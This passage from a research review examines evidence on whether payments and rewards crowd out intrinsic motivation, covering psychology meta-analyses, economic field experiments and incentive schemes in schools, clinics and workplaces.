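The results also depend on whether a reviewer looks at free choice or reported interest. In the 1999 review, engagement-contingent rewards reduced free choice by 0.40 standard deviations but reported interest by only 0.15. For performance-contingent rewards, the reductions were 0.28 and 0.01. Cameron and Pierce treated the lack of change in reported interest as reassuring, while Deci's group put more weight on free choice.

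People may give polite or careless answers about how much they enjoyed an experiment, and a question after the task may be too crude to detect a small change. Measuring how long students spend on the task when they are free to choose can also mislead, because a student who is tired after working hard for the money, or is holding out for more, will spend less time on it even if their interest has not changed.

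The right measure depends on the claim. Crowding out is a claim about behaviour, which free choice measures fairly directly. The claim that the reward made people *enjoy* the activity less has to rest on the self-reports, which provide much weaker support.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Deci's group included only measurements taken after the reward had clearly ended, and accused Cameron and Pierce of using some taken while it was still available. The objection is sound, because someone who still expects a reward may keep going to get it, which could hide a drop in interest.

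The alleged statistical errors probably explain less of the disagreement. According to Deci and colleagues, Cameron and Pierce discarded about 20 percent of the effects as outliers, compared with about 4 percent in the newer analysis. Extreme results often come from an unusual kind of reward, so discarding them can remove variation that a reviewer should explain. But Cameron and Pierce had reported their results with and without the outliers and found little difference.

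The groups also handled incomplete reports differently. If a paper gave too little information to calculate an effect, Deci's group entered zero, which would tend to make their averages smaller. In many of these cases, Cameron and Pierce used the reported direction of the effect and drew its size at random from a range consistent with the paper. That seems an odd way to fill in missing data, though it does not obviously favour either side.

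### A larger review of laboratory and workplace studies

Lehtivuori's doctoral thesis at the University of Turku, *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?* (2023), combined 142 randomised laboratory experiments from 125 published articles. For free choice, the average effect was −0.28 across all rewards, −0.42 for engagement-contingent rewards, −0.48 for completion-contingent rewards and −0.24 for performance-contingent rewards. Unexpected rewards again had no significant effect, and positive feedback had an effect of +0.33, the same as in 1999.

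Lehtivuori sorted the rewards the same way as the 1999 review, and many of the experiments must be the same. The close agreement between the two reviews shows that the earlier figures were not the result of arithmetic errors and that newer studies have not overturned them. It is not an independent test of the undermining effect, and it cannot show that this way of sorting rewards is better than Cameron's.

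The results again differed between the two measures. Engagement-contingent rewards reduced self-reported interest slightly, by 0.16, while performance-contingent rewards increased it by 0.11. People who had earned a reward for doing well reported slightly more interest in the task than unrewarded people did, but spent less free time on it. Perhaps the reward made them feel capable, which improved their opinion of the task, but also made them feel that the job was finished. The averages cannot settle this, partly because each came from a different set of experiments.

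Lehtivuori also analysed 42 samples of workers who reported how much they enjoyed their jobs. These studies recorded correlations and did not assign anyone to a pay scheme. Base salary and positive feedback each correlated weakly with intrinsic work motivation (0.19). The correlation for performance-based pay was 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero, and results varied enormously between studies. The correlation was −0.10 where employees saw performance pay more as a means of control than as information about their work.

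The workplace results do not contradict the laboratory ones, because the studies measured different things. Laboratory researchers usually take away the reward and watch what people do with one task, whereas the employees were presumably still being paid when they answered questions about their work in general. The workplace correlations also don't show the direction of cause, since people who enjoy their jobs may perform better and earn more as a result. The −0.10 correlation is especially hard to interpret because employees who already dislike their work may be more inclined to see a bonus as controlling.

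### Small samples and missing studies

A meta-analysis can average out the random error in small experiments, but it cannot recover experiments that nobody published. Unpublished experiments are a serious concern here because the samples were small. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, who later ran a field experiment on pay, found a median of 15 subjects per condition in the earlier work.

With 15 people in each of two groups, a researcher has only about a one-in-five chance of getting a statistically significant result if the true effect is −0.40 standard deviations. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 100 people per group. With only 15 per group, a difference must be about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant, nearly twice the true effect. If journals publish mainly significant results, reviewers will be averaging exaggerated estimates, and including more of these studies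 will not correct the exaggeration.

Lehtivuori included only published articles and used funnel plots to check for this problem. A funnel plot shows each experiment's effect against its precision. Small experiments should scatter widely but evenly on both sides of the average, so a gap on one side suggests that some results are missing. A common correction adds hypothetical studies to fill the gap. For free choice, Lehtivuori's plots needed this correction for completion-contingent and performance-contingent rewards but not for engagement-contingent rewards, so the engagement result looks more secure than the other two. But the check is fairly weak, because a plot can also be lopsided when small and large experiments use different tasks or rewards, and results can be missing even if the plot looks balanced.

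Cameron and Pierce found positive and negative effects about equally often in their set of studies, and studies of praise and dull tasks often gave positive results. This is some evidence that journals did not simply prefer negative findings about rewards. A preference for significant results in either direction would not by itself create the contrast between expected and unexpected rewards, but it could exaggerate that contrast, especially since researchers knew by 1973 which pattern the theory predicted. The direction of the effect for expected rewards is probably more reliable than its exact size.

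### Where the two camps agree

Both groups accept that praise usually increases intrinsic motivation, but they disagree about how far this holds. Deci and colleagues found a free-choice effect of +0.43 for college students but only +0.11 for children, which was indistinguishable from zero. In five studies that varied the tone, praise that pressured people reduced their motivation, while praise that simply told them how they had done increased it. Cameron and Pierce had earlier considered the evidence on tone too thin to analyse, and noted that Tang and Hall found no significant effect for either kind of praise.

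Since 2001 both groups have accepted that people who are promised a prize just for doing an activity they find interesting tend to spend less time on it once the prizes stop. They also agree that surprise rewards do no detectable harm, and neither group finds that paying people for a dull task makes them less willing to do it later. Cameron's group still does not accept that rewards for reaching a high standard are harmful.

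## Does pay reduce effort in real work?

The laboratory experiments mostly measured what people did in their free time after a reward had ended. Employers are usually more concerned with whether people work harder or better while the pay is on offer. Economists have tested this directly, and two of their best-known results seem to contradict each other.

### Windscreens, test questions and charity collections

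In 1994 and 1995 Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its fitters from an hourly wage to a piece rate that averaged $20 per window. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44 percent, partly because productive fitters became more likely to stay. In a 1996 draft, Lazear compared individual fitters before and after the switch and found that the same person installed about 20 percent more. Output kept rising the longer fitters had been on piece rates, although part of that may reflect slower fitters leaving.

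Safelite did not choose at random who switched first, and new managers had recently taken over. But fitters switched at different times, so Lazear could allow for changes that affected the whole company. The firm also designed the scheme carefully. It guaranteed fitters roughly their old wage, and anyone who broke a windscreen had to replace it unpaid and buy the new glass. Lazear concluded that the data refute claims that paying for output reduces it, which seems right for this firm and this rate of pay.

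In *Pay Enough* (1998; journal version 2000), Gneezy and Rustichini tested much smaller sums and found, by contrast, that the lowest rate of pay reduced scores while higher rates raised them. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 60 shekels each to sit a 50-question test, and offered some of them extra money for each correct answer. Students offered nothing extra averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those offered a tenth of a shekel, about three US cents, averaged 23.1, while those offered one shekel or three averaged 34.7 and 34.1. A perfect score at the lowest rate would have added only five shekels to the original 60.

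In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected money for charity door to door. On average, unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels, pairs promised 1 percent of their takings collected 154, and pairs promised 10 percent collected 219. Pairs promised the larger share collected more than those promised the smaller one, but no more than unpaid pairs.

The harm from small payments is less certain than its fame suggests. In both experiments the gap between small pay and no pay was significant only at the 10 percent level, and much of it came from people who barely tried. Eight of the 40 students on the lowest rate answered nothing correctly, compared with four of the 40 unpaid students. Nine of the 30 pairs on 1 percent collected nothing, compared with three unpaid pairs. When Gneezy and Rustichini dropped everyone who scored below 16, the gap on the test shrank to 2.4 points (33.1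 against 30.7), which could easily be chance. They also gave the charity instructions to whole groups of 15 pairs, two groups per condition, so one group's mood could have noticeably moved an average. However, the ten best pairs on 1 percent also collected much less than the ten best unpaid pairs, so the result doesn't depend entirely on people who gave up.

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, ran a much larger test of very low pay. They recruited 9,861 people on an online job platform, split them into 18 conditions of about 550 each, and paid everyone a flat dollar to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. People who earned an extra cent per thousand points, which took several minutes of pressing, scored 24 percent higher than people who earned nothing extra. The 208 academics who forecast the results had expected 12 percent crowding out on average. This is good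 evidence that tiny payments do not generally reduce effort, though pressing keys is dull, so people may have had little interest in the task for pay to crowd out.

### How strong pay can hide a loss of motivation

Safelite's gain and the poor results from small payments can both be true if pay weakens people's other reasons to work, as the bonus seemed to do for the German students who contributed to a common fund. DellaVigna and Pope's model of effort makes this easy to see. A worker gets some non-monetary reward $s$ from each unit of effort, such as enjoyment or a sense of duty, plus the piece rate $p$. Suppose the offer of pay also changes the non-monetary reward by $\Delta s$. In the simplest version, where each extra unit of effort costs steadily more than the last, the worker chooses

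$$e = \frac{s + \Delta s + p}{k}$$

where $k$ measures how quickly effort becomes costly.

Suppose $k = 1$ and a worker would put in 10 units of effort without a piece rate. If any piece rate reduces the non-monetary reward from 10 to 6, a rate of 1 produces 7 units of effort, and the employer is worse off than with no piece rate. A rate of 10 produces 16 units. The employer sees a 60 percent rise and has no reason to suspect a problem, but effort would have been 20 units if the non-monetary reward had stayed at 10.

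The *net effect* of the strong payment is therefore +6, and the *hidden loss* is 4. A researcher can find the net effect by comparing output before and after the payment. To find the hidden loss, the researcher also has to know what the money would have achieved by itself, which nobody observes. Lazear's data show a large net effect at Safelite, but they cannot show whether the fitters took less pride in their work than before. A generous rate might even *increase* the other motives, for instance by making the work seem important.

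Taking the pay away can help show whether the damage lasts. In the example, effort falls to 6 if it does, and returns to 10 if the damage ends with the pay. Deci used this design first, and two teams of economists have since used it with adults doing work closer to a real job.

### A bonus hour at a street festival

Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, studied 39 people whom a marketing agency had hired for an afternoon at $18 an hour. Their job was to persuade visitors at a street festival to register for a mobile payment service by sending a text message with the worker's ID number. Workers could slack because the agency could not see anyone's results and its managers could not easily watch people in the crowd. But the researchers could see when each text arrived.

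Huffman and Bognanno randomly assigned 20 workers to a bonus group. After a first period of ordinary work, they told this group that every sign-up in the next hour would earn an extra $5, and that there would be no more promotions that day. The other 19 workers heard nothing about a bonus. The table gives the approximate number of sign-ups per worker, calculated from the averages and changes they report. The figures for 14:00–15:00 are double the actual count, because half of each group was on a break at any time during that hour.

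| Period | Bonus group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45–13:00, before the bonus | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 13:00–14:00, bonus hour | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| 14:00–15:00 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 15:00–16:00 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 16:00–17:00 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The bonus group got about 80 percent more sign-ups than the control group while the bonus lasted. In the last two hours it got about 75 percent and 67 percent fewer. Over the whole afternoon both groups averaged about 12 sign-ups per worker, so the company paid each bonus worker over $30 extra on average and ended up with much the same total. (The bonus group had started a little lower, so the bonus may deserve credit for a modest gain.)

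These percentages describe small numbers of sign-ups. By the last hour, the gap was less than one sign-up per worker, about the same as before the bonus. Huffman and Bognanno point out that sign-ups cannot fall below zero, which left the bonus group little room to fall further, so they prefer to compare percentage changes from each group's starting level. On that measure, the bonus group's extra fall was clearly significant from 15:00 to 16:00, but not in the last hour alone.

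Fatigue is unlikely to explain most of the fall. In a survey Huffman and Bognanno ran several days later, the bonus group reported no more fatigue than the control group at any point in the day. Only 15 percent said they were still tired from the bonus hour after their break, and the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those workers. The workers with the most sign-ups in the bonus hour also did not slow down more later on. However, workers may not have remembered accurately how tired they had been.

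Location is a harder problem, because the researchers put the bonus group at one end of the street and the control group at the other to keep them from finding out about each other. If the crowd at the bonus end thinned out or lost interest sooner, sign-ups there would have fallen even if the workers' motivation had not changed. This is less likely because about 60,000 people visited the festival and the stalls at both ends were similar. But randomly assigning workers to groups does not make the two ends of the street equivalent, and a second festival with the ends swapped would have been very informative.

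The timing also counts slightly against the crowding-out explanation. If the bonus had changed how workers felt about the job, they should have slowed down as soon as it ended, yet in the next hour they matched the control group. Workers may instead have felt they had done their share for the day, a possibility Huffman and Bognanno raise themselves. In that case, the bonus made workers reach their own target sooner, and they might have been just as motivated the next day.

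When asked directly how having had the bonus affected the later hours, 53 percent of the bonus workers said it made the work less fun, and about 35 percent said it made the work more fun. They were not asked whether the work had become less fun than it was before the bonus, so some may just have missed the money. In exploratory analysis, the fall was steepest among workers who scored high on conscientiousness, while more extraverted workers if anything did better after the bonus. With so few workers, these personality results are best treated as ideas for another experiment.

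### Paying people to taste biscuits

The second team, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, found nothing like this. In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* (2022), they first reviewed more than 100 earlier tests. Besides the small samples, they noticed a problem with how researchers measured performance. Some measured minutes spent on the task, others output, and others speed, but no test reported all three.

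The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an unpaid student solves four puzzles in eight minutes, and a student who used to earn money solves four in six. The formerly paid student looks less motivated when judged by time spent, equally motivated by output, and more motivated by speed. A researcher who collects all three measures and reports the most striking one will find effects more often than they occur.

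Esteves-Sorenson described their own experiment in an interview with Madrian, in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. They recruited people to taste and rate biscuits for what looked like ordinary market research, with no payment except more biscuits at the end. Volunteering on these terms was the evidence that people enjoyed the task, which avoids arguments over what score on an interest questionnaire is high enough. The experiment had two sessions and three randomly assigned groups:

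- People in the surprise group learned at the start of the first session that they would earn 75 cents per biscuit, and at the start of the second that the pay had stopped.
- People in the no-surprise group knew from the start that only the first session would be paid.
- People in the control group never received any money.

In the first session, the paid tasters rated 62 percent more biscuits than the unpaid ones and worked 29 percent faster. In the second, the surprise group still rated slightly more biscuits than the control group, and rated them faster. They spent a little less time on the task, but the difference was not statistically significant. The no-surprise group's performance did not suffer either. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also looked at how many people quit, and concluded that output, speed and quitting all fit a standard economic model better than one with crowding out.

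The surprise group's ratings were apparently sloppier than the control group's after the pay ended. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce suggest that people were annoyed at losing money they had expected and responded by doing worse work. They call this evidence more speculative, and it could also mean that people cared less about the task. The difference matters to employers because saying in advance when a bonus will end can prevent disappointment, but would not necessarily protect people's interest in the work.

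This experiment seriously challenges the idea that paying people for enjoyable work reliably makes them do less of it later. It challenges the laboratory findings on free choice less strongly, because the tasters had come specifically to taste biscuits, while Deci's students could leave the puzzle and read a magazine without letting anyone down. The paid group had also had more practice, which may have kept its speed up even if it had lost some enthusiasm.

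### Selling condoms in Zambian hair salons

Crowding out should be a bigger danger where people work partly for the good it does, unlike the festival workers and biscuit tasters. Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) tested this in *No margin, no mission?* with 771 hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka who had trained to sell female condoms and give advice about HIV. The researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to four schemes and tracked sales for a year. One group of stylists sold as volunteers, one kept 10 percent of the retail price, one kept 90 percent, and one earned no money but got a star for each pack sold, shown on a chart in the salon.

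Sales were low everywhere, and more than half of the stylists never bought any stock beyond the starter supply. Volunteers sold about 7 packs each over the year, and stylists on either margin sold about 8, a difference that chance could easily explain. Stylists who earned stars sold more than 14. Giving salons in the other groups a similar chart, with stars for the average sales in the area, had no effect, so the stars were not simply advertising.

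The 10 percent margin closely resembles Gneezy and Rustichini's small payments, and it did not reduce sales. The money probably had little effect because the amounts were so small. Even the 90 percent margin paid stylists only 450 kwacha a pack, when a haircut cost about 3,000. Financial rewards did raise sales among the poorest stylists.

Ashraf and colleagues also measured how much the stylists cared about the cause by giving each 12,500 kwacha and inviting them to donate some to an HIV charity. The stylists who cared most responded more strongly than the others to both money and stars, whereas they should have responded worst to money if it drives out the wish to help. This is better evidence against crowding out than the flat average, since it concerns the people with the most motivation to lose. J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia*, a summary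 of the trial, likewise reports no evidence that financial rewards crowded out motivation. But the rewards continued throughout the year, so the trial cannot show what would have happened after they stopped.

### When incentives end in games and conservation schemes

Two publications look at what happens after incentives stop, and they reach different results. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (*Experimental Economics*, 2024) reports eight laboratory experiments on gift exchange, in which an employer offers a wage and a worker chooses how much effort to give in return. Effort costs the worker money, so a purely selfish worker would take a high wage and do as little as possible, but many people repay a generous offer with more effort. In these experiments, contracts with explicit incentives reduced this voluntary effort, and it stayed lower after the incentives ended.

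However, the workers' effort was lower mostly because employers who had used incentives went on to offer lower wages. Workers responded to a given wage in much the same way as before, so they had mostly not become less willing to return a favour. A researcher who measured only effort would have seen what looked like a lasting loss of motivation.

In *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) pooled experiments on payments for protecting nature. The 2,894 participants, who use natural resources in real life, made 44,540 decisions in simplified conservation tasks. Payments increased conservation while they lasted, and on average people did not conserve less after the payments ended. The payments worked better where local people shared the benefits of conservation than where outsiders got them, but the results after payments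 ended did not differ systematically between the two settings.

This large body of evidence from relevant participants should reduce the worry that ending a conservation scheme leaves things worse than if it had never started. However, Vorlaufer and colleagues have doubts about the experiments' validity, and choices in a short game may poorly predict how someone manages a forest after years of payments. The contrast with the gift-exchange games may be partly due to the employers in those games, since a participant whose conservation payment ends does not necessarily face someone who then treats them less generously.

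### Pooled evidence on performance

The meta-analyses of free choice and reported interest don't show whether pay reduces performance at work, so other reviewers have pooled studies of performance. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, the 2014 review by Cerasoli and colleagues, covers 183 samples and 212,468 people from schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not there were incentives, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of their work better than incentives did, but the reverse was true for quantity.

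Cerasoli and colleagues also found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when incentives depended directly on performance. They describe this as "crowding out", but it can happen without any loss of motivation. If a bonus gets bored workers to do as much as keen ones, keenness will stop predicting output, even if the keen workers are as keen as before.

Reviews of whether pay improves performance disagree. In 2010 Weibel and colleagues found that financial incentives harmed performance on interesting tasks, a result that researchers often cite in support of crowding out. In 2022 Kim and colleagues found a positive effect of pay, though 83 percent of their estimates came from laboratory experiments. In their working paper *Financial Incentives and Performance* (2022), Cala, Havranek and colleagues point out that neither review corrected for publication bias and that both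 relied mainly on psychology. They instead pooled 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies.

The studies measured such different things as school grades, blood donations and output at work, so Cala and colleagues converted every estimate to a partial correlation:

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + df}}$$

Here $t$ is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and $df$ is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations. A result with $t = 2$ and 400 degrees of freedom becomes a correlation of 0.10.

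Their correction for publication bias uses the same warning sign as a funnel plot, which is that noisy studies report bigger effects than precise ones. In the simplest version, the reviewer fits a line

$$r_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, SE_i$$

through the estimates, where $SE_i$ is the standard error of estimate $i$. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the effect that a perfectly precise study should find. Cala and colleagues found that noisier estimates were indeed more positive, and that the intercept was close to zero. Several methods that do not assume a straight line gave similar answers.

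After these corrections and adjustments for differences such as the type of task and the size of the reward, the effect of pay was near zero in every kind of field experiment the review covered. In laboratory experiments it was 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14. The review found that selective reporting in economics seems to have made pay look more effective than it is, which is the opposite of the bias psychologists worry about.

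Cala and colleagues call the laboratory effect tiny, but a correlation of 0.07 can matter in practice. Fitters at Safelite installed 2.69 windows a day under hourly pay, and their monthly averages had a standard deviation of about 1.5. If half the fitters were on piece rates, a correlation of 0.07 would correspond to about 0.2 extra windows a day, or 8 percent more output. The near-zero field result is more surprising, and hard to reconcile with the idea that financial incentives usually produce large gains. It does not rule out large gains in particular jobs, such as Safelite's, where the work was simple and easy to count and the piece rate made extra effort worthwhile.

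### Why a zero average is not evidence of crowding out

The zero average effect on performance could have arisen with or without crowding out. In the model of effort, paying people changes their effort by $(p + \Delta s)/k$. This is zero if the pay is worth 5 to the worker and destroys 5 of other motivation. It is also close to zero if the pay is worth almost nothing to the worker and destroys no other motivation, or if effort is so hard to increase that no realistic sum would make a difference. Crowding out happens only in the first case.

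Pay might achieve little for many ordinary reasons. The Zambian stylists could earn far more from a haircut than from selling condoms. A pupil may want the money for a better grade but not know how to improve, in which case paying for steps such as reading might work better than paying for results. Cala and colleagues also suggest that thinking about the reward may distract people from the task, which would hurt performance without reducing their interest. Poor measures of performance would also pull the estimates towards zero. Finally, an average can hide opposite reactions, as when some festival workers found their job less fun after the bonus and others found it more fun.

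Conversely, a positive average does not show that motivation survived. A convincing test for a hidden loss has to predict how much people would do for the money if their motivation were intact. DellaVigna and Pope came close. They used the scores of people who earned nothing extra, one cent or ten cents per hundred points to estimate how effort responds to pay, and then predicted the score at a tenth of a cent. If being paid at all had damaged people's other motives, the damage should have been easiest to see at this rate, because there was so little money to offset it. People scored about as high as predicted, which is good evidence that they lost little or no motivation on this task. Nobody seems to have run the same test at this scale on work that people love.

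## What happens when people are rewarded for steps rather than results?

Safelite paid for installed windows and the festival agency paid for sign-ups, so both rewarded results. The Dallas scheme was closer to a step-level reward, since it paid pupils for reading in the hope of better test scores. Schools, clinics and employers have tried several other rewards of this kind. When one disappoints, it helps to find out why. People may have ignored the reward, done more of the rewarded step without getting a better result, or got a better result while their other work suffered.

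### Paying pupils for reading, behaviour, tests or grades

The study that included Dallas also tested payments for results. In New York, Fryer paid fourth graders up to $250 and seventh graders up to $500 for their scores on ten tests during the year. In Chicago, ninth graders earned $50 for an A, $35 for a B and $20 for a C in each of five courses, every five weeks. The average pupil there earned almost $700 over the year.

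A scheme in Washington, DC, mostly rewarded steps. Pupils in sixth to eighth grade earned money for attendance, good behaviour, short tests and two other things that each school chose, such as homework (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016, *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*). The table shows how the payments in each city affected scores on separate tests that pupils were not paid for. The figures are in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets.

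| City | Pupils earned money for | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Books | +0.012 (0.069) | +0.079 (0.086) |
| New York, fourth grade | Test scores | −0.026 (0.034) | +0.062 (0.047) |
| Chicago | Course grades | −0.006 (0.028) | −0.010 (0.023) |
| Washington, per year | Attendance, behaviour, short tests and others | +0.146 (0.020) | +0.139 (0.020) |

Only Washington shows a clear gain, and it is less certain than it looks from the small standard errors. Pupils at the same school share teachers and local events, so the results of the thousands of pupils in the 34 schools are not fully independent. When Fryer and colleagues allowed for this, the standard errors tripled or quadrupled. The first-year gains were still significant, but the two-year average was just short of significance.

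Paid pupils in Washington also committed 28 percent fewer behavioural offences and reported doing more homework, but they were no more likely than unpaid pupils to say that they worked hard in general. The payments seem to have improved the specific things they covered. There was no sign that they reduced pupils' interest, which rose slightly on a questionnaire.

The Dallas average may combine opposite effects. Pupils who took the reading test in English gained 0.173 standard deviations, while pupils in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, lost 0.118. Chance could explain the loss, which had a standard error of 0.104, but Fryer suggests that the reward may have confused weaker readers of Spanish. About two-fifths of the books the bilingual pupils read were in English, although they had 90 percent of their lessons in Spanish. If Fryer is right, these pupils were rewarded for a step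 that was wrong for them.

Fryer concluded in a 2010 working paper that paying for inputs raised achievement and paying for outputs did not. His journal article a year later described the average effect as statistically zero in all three cities it covered, including Dallas. The working paper reported a gain of 0.180 in reading comprehension in Dallas. That is very close to the later figure for pupils who took the English test, so it probably left out those who took the Spanish one. The journal article is the better guide to the scheme as a whole.

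A plausible explanation for why payments for results achieved so little is that pupils did not know how to raise their scores. In New York, researchers followed twelve pupils and asked them after each test how they could earn more next time. The pupils were excited about the money but struggled to answer. They talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers, and none of them mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. Pupils in Dallas only had to read a book to earn money, so they did not need a plan for raising their scores. The evidence for this explanation is limited, since the interviews covered only twelve pupils in one city. Fryer also considers other explanations, including poor self-control and a sense that test scores depend too much on luck.

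Hirshleifer, an economist, made the comparison more directly by randomly assigning pupils to a reward for a learning activity, a reward for test performance or no reward. Pupils rewarded for the activity performed 0.58 standard deviations better than unrewarded pupils and 0.34 better than pupils rewarded for test performance. The activity reward worked especially well for pupils who gave the present a lot of weight relative to the future. That fits the self-control explanation, because a pupil who finds it hard to work for a distant test may still work for a reward that comes sooner.

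### A maths reward that hurt the weakest pupils in Houston

A trial in Houston shows that rewarding a step can greatly increase it without improving the result much. In 25 of 50 schools, fifth graders earned $2 for each maths objective they mastered in a software program. To master an objective, they had to complete a practice sheet and then pass a short test on it. Parents also earned $2 per objective, plus $20 for each meeting with a teacher, and teachers could earn fees and bonuses. The other 25 schools had the same software without the payments.

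Pupils in the paid schools mastered more than twice as many objectives as those in the unpaid schools. When the researchers raised the payment from $2 to $6 for one week, pupils mastered almost six objectives, up from just over two a week. The number of objectives mastered rose by 1.08 standard deviations, but scores on the state maths test rose by only 0.076.

Part of the problem was that the objectives did not match the test well. Only 105 of the 152 objectives corresponded to anything in the Texas standards, and 91 of those belonged to three of the test's six sections. Scores in those three sections rose by 0.112 standard deviations, compared with 0.031 in the other three, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

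Meanwhile, the pupils did slightly worse in subjects that earned them nothing. On a second, national test, they scored 0.044 standard deviations lower in reading, 0.085 lower in science and 0.055 lower in social studies than pupils in the unpaid schools. They seem to have shifted effort from these subjects to maths, perhaps at home as well as in class, since parents in the paid schools became more likely to ask about maths than about reading. Teachers spending longer on maths cannot fully explain the lower scores, because the reading losses came from schools where maths and reading had different teachers. However, most of these average effects on test scores were no longer statistically significant once Fryer and colleagues allowed for similarities between pupils at the same school.

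The differences between strong and weak pupils were more robust. The fifth of pupils with the best earlier scores gained 0.18 standard deviations in maths, and their scores in other subjects did not fall. The weakest fifth also mastered more objectives, but their maths scores did not improve and their scores in unpaid subjects fell by 0.109 standard deviations.

Another version of the study, Fryer, Devi and Holden (2012), looked at the same pupils a year after the payments ended. The weakest fifth scored 0.223 standard deviations lower in maths and 0.170 lower in reading than similar pupils in the unpaid schools. By the second year, according to the 2016 version, the maths gap had mostly gone, but the gap in unpaid subjects was still 0.135 standard deviations. These results are more worrying than the brief dips in some laboratory studies because they concern real schoolwork and at least part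 of the loss lasted two years.

The paid pupils' answers to a questionnaire about interest and enjoyment hardly differed from those of unpaid pupils, so the loss did not obviously come from enjoying schoolwork less. Fryer and colleagues think the weaker pupils became discouraged about their own ability. A pupil who works through dozens of extra objectives and still does badly on the state test may reasonably conclude that she is bad at maths, then put in less effort the next year.

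To check this, they identified pupils whose test scores were much lower than their number of objectives predicted. The next year, these pupils scored 0.252 standard deviations below pupils who had scored about as predicted, while pupils who had scored above the prediction were 0.498 standard deviations above that same comparison group. The pattern fits the explanation, but it could also arise if the number of objectives was a poor measure of ability. A pupil who is better at maths than her number of objectives suggests would tend to score above the prediction one year and do well the next, whatever she believed about herself.

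### Input and output contracts for maternity care

Payments for steps should matter most when people do not know how to get the result. Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, set out this argument in a simple model and tested it with maternity-care providers in rural Karnataka, India. In the model, a patient's health is

$$y = h(\theta_1 e_1, \theta_2 e_2, \varepsilon)$$

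where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the provider's inputs, such as two kinds of treatment, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are how well each one works in that provider's hands, and $\varepsilon$ is luck. An input contract pays an amount $w(e_1, e_2)$ that depends only on the treatments given. A provider who cares only about money and effort then chooses the inputs that maximise

$$U(w(e_1, e_2)) - v_1(e_1) - v_2(e_2)$$

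where $U$ is the value of the payment to the provider and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the costs of supplying each input. The terms for how well the treatments work have dropped out. A provider with mistaken ideas about medicine therefore makes the same choices as an expert, and those choices are good if the people who wrote the contract picked the right treatments.

An output contract pays for the output $y$ instead, so the provider's beliefs about what works affect every decision. Poorly trained providers may put their effort in the wrong place, but experts can use knowledge of their own patients that the people who wrote the contract lack. Providers also bear the risk of bad luck and may want extra pay for it.

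In the trial, which ran from 2012 to 2014, Mohanan and colleagues randomly assigned providers to an input contract, an output contract or neither. Input contracts paid providers for following medical guidelines, while output contracts paid them for low rates of heavy bleeding after birth and three other serious outcomes, including newborn death. Heavy bleeding fell by about 21 percent under both contracts, and neither contract changed the other outcomes.

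The average payment was about $252 under the input contracts and $1,033 under the output contracts. The researchers had no way to set equivalent rates in advance, and they do not know how little they could have paid for the same results under either contract, so the difference does not show that paying for steps is four times as efficient.

Under the output contracts, rates of heavy bleeding were 9 percentage points lower for providers with advanced qualifications than for less qualified providers. The highly qualified providers also reported trying new ways of delivering care. Under the input contracts, the two groups did about equally well. The model predicts this pattern, but highly qualified providers may differ from others in more than their knowledge.

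The researchers also tried to prevent providers from neglecting unrewarded work by writing contracts that covered all the major parts of maternity care. A provider who sent risky patients elsewhere would have lost the payment, and the researchers found no sign of providers doing so. The rewarded steps were also well chosen, since they came from medical guidelines.

### Paying clinics for more patients in the Congo

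A trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo had a worse result. It took place in 152 health facilities in Haut-Katanga in 2011 and 2012 (J-PAL, *The Impact of Fee-for-Service Schemes on Health Service Utilization*). Some facilities received funding that depended on how many patients they treated in important services such as child vaccination, according to a report of a talk on the trial from NCID (2015), a research centre at the University of Navarra. Others received fixed payments. Treating more patients was a step towards better health in the area.

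Huillery and Seban (2021), in *Financial Incentives, Efforts, and Performances in the Health Sector*, found that people used services, the rewarded step, slightly less where funding depended on the number of patients. An earlier version, *Money for Nothing* (2017), reports declines in treatment for illness and in care after birth. It also reports that the final result, health, was slightly worse among newborns.

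But the staff had not lost their willingness to work. In another version of the paper, Huillery and Seban (2020) say that performance fell even though health workers put in more effort. An early draft, *Financial Incentives are Counterproductive in Non-Profit Sectors*, attributes the problem to patients' demand, which did not respond as the scheme required. A nurse can offer more vaccinations, for example, but cannot make parents bring their children in. If the researchers had measured only the number of patients, the incentives would have seemed to crowd out the staff's motivation.

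The trial also compared two ways of funding clinics and had no unfunded group. Tying money to patient numbers did worse than fixed funding, which is a good reason not to do it. But we cannot tell from the trial what the clinics would have done without either.

### Awards for turning up

Attendance is a common target for step rewards because it is easy to count and people usually have to be present to learn or work. Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016), in *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*, studied an attendance award at one of five industrial laundry plants. The award improved the attendance of employees who had often been late, but only temporarily. Some workers gamed it by adjusting their behaviour to the eligibility rules.

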